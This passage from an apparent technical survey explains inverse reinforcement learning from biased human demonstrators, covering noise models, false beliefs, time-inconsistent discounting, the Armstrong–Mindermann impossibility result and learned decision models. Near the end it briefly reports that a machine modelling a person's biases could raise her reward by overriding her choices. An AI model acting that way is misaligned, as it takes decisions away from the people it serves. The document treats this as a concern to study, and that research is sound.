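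A demonstrator's myopia can even help a learner that knows about it. In another version of the grid world, the far reward is 4 and the near one is either 1 or 0. A rational demonstrator walks round the hole to the far reward in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart from her behaviour. A myopic demonstrator with a horizon of five steps goes for the near reward only when it is 1.

The driving simulation gave the same result. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights she placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. When the learner knew the horizon, its log loss was 0.69 for a horizon of three, 0.82 for five and 1.38 for seven. Guessing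 uniformly among the four weights would have scored ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the weight from drivers who planned seven steps ahead.

In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the demonstrator, given enough data, revealed more about the reward than a rational one would. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

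A rational person does the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose one action is worth θ, a whole number from 1 to 100, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first, so an observer learns nothing about θ from the choice. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows the exact probability and β can work out θ. In practice, the observer has only a sample of choices. With β = 1, the probability is 99.3% for θ = 5 and 99.8% for θ = 6, so telling them apart takes thousands of choices.

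### Estimating the noise instead of fixing it

The Boltzmann-rational learner in those tests kept β at 10 regardless of how the demonstrator behaved, so some of the harm may have come from fixing β rather than from failing to model the bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β instead. They first collected five responses from each simulated person for each of four known rewards and chose the β that best explained them. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses.

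In grid worlds with noisy demonstrators, the fitted β led to much better decisions than the common default of β = 1 and did about as well as the true β. Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β also helped when simulated people had systematic biases and in a study with real people. A fitted β falls when behaviour is hard to explain, so the learner gives that behaviour less weight as evidence about the reward, even though β doesn't describe the systematic bias itself.

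Earlier results showed that a β that is wrong everywhere only rescales the inferred reward, but they assumed that the learner has unlimited data and can choose rewards of any size. Here the learner had five responses and a fixed list of 1,000 rewards, and overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose that, for some drinker, tea is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than coffee. She in fact prefers tea, but her β is only 0.5, so there is a 28% chance that she picks coffee in at least three of five choices. After three coffees and two teas, a learner with the right β gives the wrong preference a probability of 62%, while a learner that assumes β = 5 gives it 99%.

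(Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that any β will do if the person never errs. It leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. With the denominator included, a stronger preference for the chosen option always fits such a person better than the true one.)

This method needs the known rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), β cannot be identified without them, because doubling β and halving the reward leaves the choices unchanged. The survey also describes a simpler safeguard, which is to assume that people follow the Boltzmann-rational model 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With two options, each choice then has a probability of at least 5%, so a single mistake can count against the true reward by at most 19 to 1.

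When there are many demonstrators, some will be more reliable than others. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a separate β_i and a separate error ε_i in the reward weights. Demonstrator i is then soft-optimal for the weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the true reward that everyone shares. Maximum likelihood adjusts θ in the direction

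Σ_i β_i × (feature totals of demonstrator i − feature totals the model predicts for i)

so the more precise demonstrators count for more. The method needs no advance information about who is an expert.

But it can't fully separate noise from error. Beliaev and Pedarsani's proof shows that each person's behaviour depends only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i). Suppose this product is 1.5 for one tea drinker and 0.5 for another. They may share a true preference of 1 and differ in precision, with β at 1.5 and 0.5. If they are equally precise, the first may overrate tea by 0.5 and the second underrate it by 0.5, or the first may be right about tea and the second underrate it by 1. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is only one of several that fit best. Their main aim is a policy better than the average demonstrator's, which is easier than finding the true preferences.

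*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β when learning from people's comparisons of pairs of language model answers. It uses a lower β where a bias is expected, so that those judgements count for less. This works if other, better judgements are informative about the same reward, but lowering β can't reverse a bias by itself. If 73% of people prefer the longer of two equally good answers, every positive β implies that the longer one is better. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 even increases the inferred difference in reward from 1 to 2.

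### False beliefs about the environment

Someone who misunderstands a machine may act sensibly on her own beliefs and still do the wrong thing. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model her as soft-optimal, but replace the true transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equation with the ones she believes. Their method has three steps:

1. Watch the person attempt tasks whose rewards are known.
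2. Find the beliefs under which her actions would have been most probable, given that her action values must satisfy the soft Bellman equation.
3. Keep those beliefs fixed and use MCE inference to find her reward in a new task.

Suppose going left is worth 2 more to a player than going right, but she thinks the left and right keys are swapped. With α = 1, and if nothing later depends on the move, she presses "right" 88% of the time. A learner that assumes she understands the keys infers that going right is worth 2 more, which reverses her preference and gives the maximum STARC distance of 1. If the learner knows her beliefs, it infers her preference correctly and the distance is 0.

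The learner needs to know the rewards because a player who wants to go right and understands the keys leaves the same record as one who wants to go elsewhere but misunderstands them. Reddy and colleagues use several practice tasks because, if the target were always in the same place, the learner could explain any action by supposing that the player expected it to lead straight there. They also try limiting the player's possible beliefs to outcomes that some action can actually produce. This helps when the player's confusion is the same everywhere, but is less reliable when it varies from place to place.

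The reward inference experiment used a 7 × 7 grid and simulated users who had the four direction keys mixed up. Performance was measured by the true reward earned by a policy that optimised the inferred reward. Standard MCE inference failed to learn useful rewards from these users, but the same algorithm recovered accurate ones when it used the learned model of their beliefs. A third version, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, beat random behaviour but did much worse than learning the beliefs first.

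Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, and their actions suggested they believed the game was slower than it was. A program used these inferred beliefs to work out where each key press was meant to take the craft, and chose an action that would take it there in the real game. Players made significantly more successful landings with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, though the assisted craft also moved 30% more slowly, which may itself have made the game easier. The experiment did not test whether the method infers human rewards correctly.

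### Limited attention

People also plan badly when they understand the rules but fail to notice something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who chooses a set of objects C to attend to and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of each set is proportional to

exp( V(C) − |C| + λ·φ(C) )

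Here V(C) is the reward the resulting plan would actually earn, |C| is the number of objects, and φ(C) counts the objects of each type. The weights λ represent the driver's habits. For example, a negative weight for ice means she tends to overlook it.

In a simple driving grid, ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100. A simulated driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over a patch in a fairly safe place but avoids one near parked cars. When the weight is −100, the driver crosses both patches.

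Banerjee and colleagues then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by inferring an unusual reward. They gave the learner the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor, β and the rate of random actions. The fitted policy was still noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had used two icy gaps between traffic cones about equally often, but the fitted policy used the first and mostly avoided the second. In this case, no setting of the standard model reproduced the driver's behaviour, so the model failed even at imitation.

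Behaviour reveals inattention only where the stakes are low enough for people to be inattentive, so estimating the weights worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. A driver who ignores a parked car and hits it loses 100 and misses the reward of 100 for reaching the goal, so attending to the car raises the exponent in the formula by about 200 − 1 + λ. The simulated weights ranged from −50 to 50, so the driver was practically certain to notice the car whatever her weight.

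The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. Each simulated driver kept the same focus throughout a trip. More importantly for IRL, Banerjee and colleagues assume the reward is known and infer only the bias, leaving joint inference of the two to future work.

### People who are still learning

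These methods assume that a person's bias stays the same while the observer watches, but a newcomer to a task makes mistakes that disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, which depends on how that person learns.

Suppose we know only that the person being observed has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall from the best choice falls to zero. An observer can then find her best action by assuming it is the one she took last. The observer's total loss exceeds the bound on her own by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to find the rest of her preferences. For example, a diner who orders curry every night may love curry or may like every dish equally.

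The observer can infer more if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. The observer counts all her choices so far and converts the frequencies into rewards in the usual way, as if she were not learning. If the total error in her estimates grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

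For example, a drinker might need 100 mornings to discover that she prefers tea. She picks tea on half of those mornings and on 73% of mornings afterwards. After 200 mornings she has had tea on 61.5% of them, so the observer infers a gap of 0.47 when the true gap is 1. After 1,000 mornings the inferred gap is 0.88. More data removes the error here because the bias wears off. The error shrinks slowly for options she seldom picks, since the error bound has the smallest choice probability in its denominator. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the observer knows β.

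### People who change their minds

People may keep putting things off even with practice. Exponential discounting, which weights a reward at delay t by γ^t, is the only kind of discounting under which plans never change merely because time has passed. Hyperbolic discounting, which uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), fits studies of human behaviour better. This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 1 and t in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

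Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, the effort of exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

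Her choice depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it.

The hyperbolic update in the earlier table can't produce this conflict. It gives a reward R that is n steps away a value of R/(1 + nkR), and the inverse of that value is 1/R + nk. Delaying both rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to both inverses, so the ranking of the two rewards never changes.

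Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, capture the conflict by keeping track of the delay d:

value of a at delay d = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of the next action at delay d + 1

The naive person assumes that her later self will still apply today's delays, while the sophisticated person knows that her later self will measure delays again from d = 0. The model also allows either type of person to have false beliefs about the world, such as whether a restaurant is open. The learner jointly infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate k and noise, and whether she is naive or sophisticated.

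In one example, someone eats out three times. Twice she ends up at a donut shop, and once she takes a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding the donut shop on the direct route. A learner that allows only for noise infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The learner that allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, since only someone who expects to be tempted would take the detour.

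False beliefs can explain the same detour. If the detour also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner can't rule this out from one trip, and people shown the same trip suggested both explanations.

There is little evidence that these inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues compared them with the judgements of 50 human observers, 54% of whom thought the diner in the first example preferred the café. With so few observers, that result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Because the diner was invented, the inferences can only be tested against observers' judgements.

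Skalse and Abate identify a deeper problem, which remains even when the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data. Here are two naive gym-goers who both discount hyperbolically with k = 1:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit | Value of buying, at the outset | Value of exercising, once a member | Best plan at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise |
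| Likes buying memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home |

With β = 1, the two behave identically, each buying a membership 73% of the time and then exercising 27% of the time. An assistant designed to help them act on their long-term interests, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell which is which from their behaviour.

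Their theorem shows that this happens almost everywhere. In any environment with a fixed maximum length where actions affect the next state, if the person's weight on a reward one step away differs from γ, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds for noisy versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated people. The gym-goers meet the condition because their weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

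This is ambiguity rather than structural bias, but it does more harm than ordinary potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged at the person's own γ. Evans and colleagues could draw a conclusion about the café because they assumed in advance which things had utility. Similarly, in the gym case, only the first row of the table fits if the observer knows β and knows that buying a membership is worth −1 in itself.

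### When the assumed bias is the wrong one

A bias model can be wrong about the form of a bias or its strength. In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, a model with the right form but the wrong strength often still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did a model that treated a person who ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon as one with a low discount factor, or the reverse. The bounds of Hong and colleagues also suggest that a small error about myopia or false beliefs does limited harm when the demonstrator is soft-optimal, because it changes the predicted behaviour only slightly.

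Confusing a naive person with a sophisticated one can do more damage than those mistakes within one family of biases, even though both people discount the future identically. Suppose the gym-goer who wants to be fit is sophisticated. She expects to go home without exercising, so buying a membership is worth −1 to her. With β = 1, she buys one 27% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time.

A learner that is given the fee but assumes she is naive will wrongly conclude that she seldom buys because the plan looked worthless to her from the start, since a naive person expects to follow her plan. It infers that the benefit of exercise is at most 6 and the effort at most 4, when they are 30 and 16. At γ = 0.9, it estimates the value of the whole plan to be at most 0.26, when the true value is 8.9.

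A learner that correctly assumes she is sophisticated can't find the benefit either. It learns only that the effort exceeds half the benefit by 1, which is consistent with a benefit of 30 and with many other values. The wrong model gives a much narrower range, which excludes the true value. Both models fit her behaviour perfectly, so the observer needs other evidence to choose between them, such as whether she would pay for a commitment that forced her to exercise. Another option is to learn the form of the bias from data, which requires assumptions of its own.

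## Learning the decision model from data

One reason to learn the decision model from data along with the reward is that no list of known biases is complete, and an analyst who picks the wrong bias can infer the wrong reward even when the model fits perfectly. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees, can't separate what a person wants from how she goes about getting it.

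### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann call the decision model a planner, p. It turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. They suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer's task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward for which

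p(R) = π

For every reward, some planner satisfies this equation (Theorem 1). The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Take the naive gym-goer who wants to be fit, but without any noise in her choices. She buys a membership and then goes home instead of exercising. Every row of this table reproduces her behaviour exactly:

| Planner | Reward | Best plan for that reward at γ = 0.9 |
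|---|---|---|
| True: naive hyperbolic discounting | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit | Buy and exercise |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | All plans are equal |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Buy and go home |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Don't buy |
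| Reversed: does what the true planner would do for the opposite reward | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefit | Buy and go home |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Only the true pair would lead an assistant to encourage her to exercise.

This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. Watching her in more environments doesn't help either, because a planner can specify her behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward compatible with the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, an assistant that always serves tea may be wrong every morning. If it tosses a coin instead, it will be wrong only half of the time, and no other policy guarantees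 better.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

The degenerate planners look contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. By this measure the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible (Proposition 7):

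1. Take the shortest program that outputs any pair compatible with the behaviour. One more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for the policy.
2. A further short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c depends on the programming language and not on the person.

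In ordinary programming languages c should be small, though one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the true one, since it needs only two extra minus signs (Proposition 8).

Other measures of simplicity don't help. If long running times count against a pair, the indifferent planner still does well, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. A limit on the planner's complexity alone allows the greedy planner, and a limit on the reward's complexity alone allows a reward of zero. Accurate prediction doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. An indifferent planner can contain the true planner and the true reward as a subroutine, use them to compute what the person will do, and ignore the reward it was given.

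Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A pair that people would accept as reasonable has to specify how far the person falls short of rationality in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to separate the digits' effect on each price from the effect of the person's liking for the goods. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't contain these judgements about what is rational, so describing the true pair takes extra information.

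Critics have replied that this shows only that the true pair is complex, and that human behaviour is complex too. If a planner and a reward really do produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe it. Critics also say that the same argument would count against preferring simplicity in physics. That preference serves physicists well, even though one could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in degenerate ways, for instance by writing the whole history into the laws.

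The first reply is fair, and the conjecture remains unproved. But even if the true pair were the simplest, its advantage would be small. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so if c is 5, the true pair is at most 32 times as probable as each degenerate one. More data can't increase that advantage, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. The comparison with physics is weaker, because physicists mainly want correct predictions. Here the observer already has those, and wants the reward in order to judge which of the person's actions were mistakes.

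### What the theorem leaves open

Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem is about learning the reward and the decision model together from a single stream of data. It doesn't apply if the learner has other data or makes stronger assumptions.

Inferring rewards also requires assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they routinely judge what others want and often agree. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that preferences are an interpretation people instinctively apply to each other, and that they feel like facts about the world because of this agreement.

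Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but Bob is playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he will probably win. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Anyone who could read her decision algorithm would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. If Alice is human, that would require knowing what her brain activity represents.

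### A neural network as the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether fairly weak assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption still allows the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

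Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network modeled on repeated Bellman updates. At each of ten steps, it computes the value of every grid square from the values of nearby squares, taking the maximum over actions. Its adjustable weights take the place of the transition probabilities, so different weights can produce different biases. Gradient descent, which improves a fit through many small adjustments, can either hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the observed policies, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards.

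In the version with known rewards, the learner fitted the network to 7,000 policies and their rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the version that assumes near-optimality, the learner first fitted the network to 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. It then adjusted the network's weights and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the demonstrator.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that held a reward or a penalty. There were six types of agent: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. An overconfident agent overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve agents in all.

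Shah and colleagues planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns below average their results over six demonstrators each:

| Learner's decision model | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
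| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Compared with assuming Boltzmann rationality, learning the planner from known rewards cut the average loss by about half, from 20.3 points to 10.5. The near-optimal start cut it by a third.

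Known rewards helped with some demonstrators but not others. For the noisy naive demonstrator, the score rose from 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption to 98.5%, but for the noisy overconfident one it fell from 84.1% to 79.2%. When the demonstrators had no noise, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning how they planned. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, and that going there and staying is nearly enough for a full score. The measure is therefore lenient, because a learner can misjudge most other squares and still score well.

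The neural network also introduces error because it only approximates planning. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network learned from known rewards and 88.5% for the one with a near-optimal start. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the near-optimal start, but in its table that figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the weights and rewards in turn.) Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

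That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. The exact planner scored 95.8% on them, even though its model was wrong for five of the six. But it did badly on several of the noisy demonstrators, and over all twelve it scored 17.6 points below the network learned from known rewards. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that allows for noise, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

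Another result illustrates the impossibility theorem. When the learner adjusted the weights and rewards together without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards yielded only 2.6% of the maximum. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed but the rewards had not. For the optimal demonstrator, the version without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with it and 25.7% for the exact planner. High accuracy is hard to achieve because many squares have several equally good moves. Still, the method that predicted best inferred a nearly worthless reward, so predictive accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing between the learned decision models.

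### From behaviour straight to reward

If the learner has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises a set of demonstrations, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of those predictions.

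Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the rewards compatible with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. An optimal policy for that average reward maximises expected reward given the observed behaviour.

The two noisy gym-goers from the earlier example behave identically, although one wants to be fit and the other likes buying memberships. The network can't tell them apart, but it can learn how common each type is from the labelled examples. If 90% of such people in the training data want to be fit, the network learns rewards of −0.8 for buying, −14.5 for exercising and 27 for the benefit. An assistant that uses these rewards will encourage everyone to exercise, which is right for nine people in ten.

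The method did well on simulated robot-arm tasks in which the demonstrations were misleading. Scores were averaged over the episode, with 1 meaning that the arm or object was at the goal and 0 that it was as far away as at the start. In one test, the demonstrating arm circled around the mirror image of the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, against 0.96 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81, meaning that the arm was further from the goal, on average, than at the start. In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at the goal, but the demonstrations only showed it gesturing towards the goal. The policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, against 0.90 for the true reward and about 0 for the imitation methods.

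These results used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, and the arm again circling the mirror image, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing. Some failures occurred because the labelled states didn't cover all the states the new policy might visit, and the policy reached states where the inferred reward was too high.

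A variant that predicted the goal's position instead of the reward needed less data. With 80 tasks it scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for picking and placing, while the reward version scored 0.81 and 0.50 even with 10,000 labels per task. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to policies that exploit small errors in a learned reward. But the variant works only if the designer already knows everything about the reward except the goal's position.

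Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of their method on the grid-world test of Shah and colleagues, with the same total number of policies. It scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards on every one. This suggests that the earlier method's lower scores came mostly from its neural planner rather than from a lack of data. However, the training and test rewards came from the same random generator, so the network could also learn what a typical reward looks like, and no such generator is known for real people's rewards.

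The method doesn't assume a decision model, but it does assume that the people it is used on behave like those in the training data. If a network is trained on arms that circle the mirror image of the goal and is then given an arm that goes straight to its goal, it will place the goal on the wrong side. More demonstrations from the second arm won't correct this, so there is again a structural bias, now caused by the difference between the two groups of demonstrators. Because all the demonstrations were simulated, these experiments don't show how much people's behaviour varies between tasks with known rewards and tasks with unknown rewards.

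Learning rewards without modelling biases may have another advantage. A machine with an accurate model of a person's biases can identify when her choices serve her badly, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine built to maximise her reward could then increase it by overriding those choices. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) presents a paper by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who argue that AI systems should learn preferences, labelled as such, rather than biases.

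### Freeing part of the Boltzmann model

Other researchers keep the Boltzmann-rational formula and learn only part of it from data. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with β(s), which can differ between states. This could describe the man who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening.

As with a constant β, choices in a single state can't separate β(s) from the size of the reward, so the learner needs an assumption that links the states. If the man chose between tea and coffee at both times of day, and the difference in reward between them stayed the same, the 88% share for tea in the morning and a 62% share in the evening would imply that β was about four times as high in the morning.

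*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations. People may neglect some features of a task, so the robot directs their attention to the ones that the first set left unclear and collects more demonstrations. The learner fits a separate set of rationality values to each set of demonstrations but assumes one reward for both, so a feature that someone ignored at first may still turn out to matter to her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's planning horizon vary with the state, instead of her noise.

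### Consistent mistakes

People also tend to repeat the same mistake, while the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models treat each choice as independent of earlier ones. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. Given that she prefers shorter routes, the model still predicts B on the fifth day, because her past choices don't affect its prediction.

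Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person picks a whole policy and sticks to it:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total discounted reward. After four days on route A, policies that favour A become much more probable, so the model predicts A again.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over them with a neural network. Its inputs are the current state and a list of random numbers, and each list produces one complete policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from each other. It requires the reward function but no human data. To predict a particular person's actions, they train a second network on thousands of simulated episodes to predict later actions from earlier ones.

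In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens tested. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, though it had to learn a player's habits from only the current episode, which lasted less than three minutes. Programs trained to cooperate with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model.

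The reward was known in all of these tests, so they measure only prediction and cooperation. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward inference too, but leave that for future work. They have good reason to expect this, because a Boltzmann-rational learner finds the right optimal policies when the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other, and a person who keeps repeating a mistake violates that condition.

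In a simplified version of the walker's choice, suppose the learner doesn't know which route is better and thinks it equally likely that A is worth 1 more than B or 1 less. If the walker chooses independently each day with β = 1, each day on route A multiplies the odds that A is better by e ≈ 2.7. After four days on A the learner is 98% sure that A is better, and after a month it is practically certain. Now suppose instead that the walker chose once between always taking A and always taking B, with β set so that she picks the better policy 73% of the time. Her four days on A then count as one choice, so the learner is 73% sure after four days and still 73% sure after a month.

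The learner is now less likely to mistake a habit for a strong preference, but it also learns less from someone who repeats a good choice. To learn more, it would have to observe that person in other situations or observe other people.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the model assumes a person's policy stays fixed, so it doesn't describe someone who is still learning the way. It also bases each policy's probability on how much reward the policy earns, with no allowance for mistakes that many people share. If ten walkers take route A because they all have the same faulty map, the learning algorithm will treat their choices as independent and conclude with near certainty that A is better.

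## Fixing the reward with known rewards or several environments

Even a learner with the right decision model needs a further assumption to identify a single reward, because a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the state values V. Cao and colleagues note that with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. The learner therefore needs one more number per state, and if it assumes the wrong ones, collecting more data won't correct the error.

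### The log-policy reward

The easiest choice, V = 0 everywhere, gives R = α log π. This reward fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly but is useless for predicting what she would do if her environment changed.

A trader can open a market stall or stay at home. Staying at home gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Opening gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to state s1, where she either packs up, for a reward of −1, or trades for one last season, for a reward of 1. Both end the episode. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, s1 has a soft value of log(e^−1 + e^1) = 1.127, so opening has a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.127 = 0.514. She opens the stall 63% of the time, and in s1 she trades 88% of the time.

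The log-policy reward is log 0.63 = −0.47 for opening, −0.98 for staying at home, −0.13 for trading on and −2.13 for packing up. The soft value of each state is the log of the summed action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. This holds for any transition probabilities and any γ, so under this reward, where an action leads never affects its value.

Now suppose the town starts refusing half of all permits, after the trader has paid for her stall. Opening then leads to s1 half of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Opening is now worth −0.5 + 0.45 × 1.127 = 0.007, so she opens 50% of the time, but the log-policy reward still predicts 63%. If the town refused every permit, she would open 38% of the time, and the log-policy reward would still predict 63%.

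A learner can end up with this reward by accident. Cao and colleagues show that guided cost learning, if extended to random outcomes and rewards that change over time, reaches a perfect fit with exactly this reward.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually supply the missing numbers with an anchor action, whose reward they take as known in every state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give the general formula. For a soft-optimal demonstrator and an anchor action a₀, it works like this:

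1. Write down the value of each state in terms of the anchor: V(s) = R(s,a₀) − α log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s') | s,a₀].
2. Solve these equations together. There is one per state, they are linear in V, and they have a single solution because γ is below 1.
3. Compute every other reward from R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s') | s,a].

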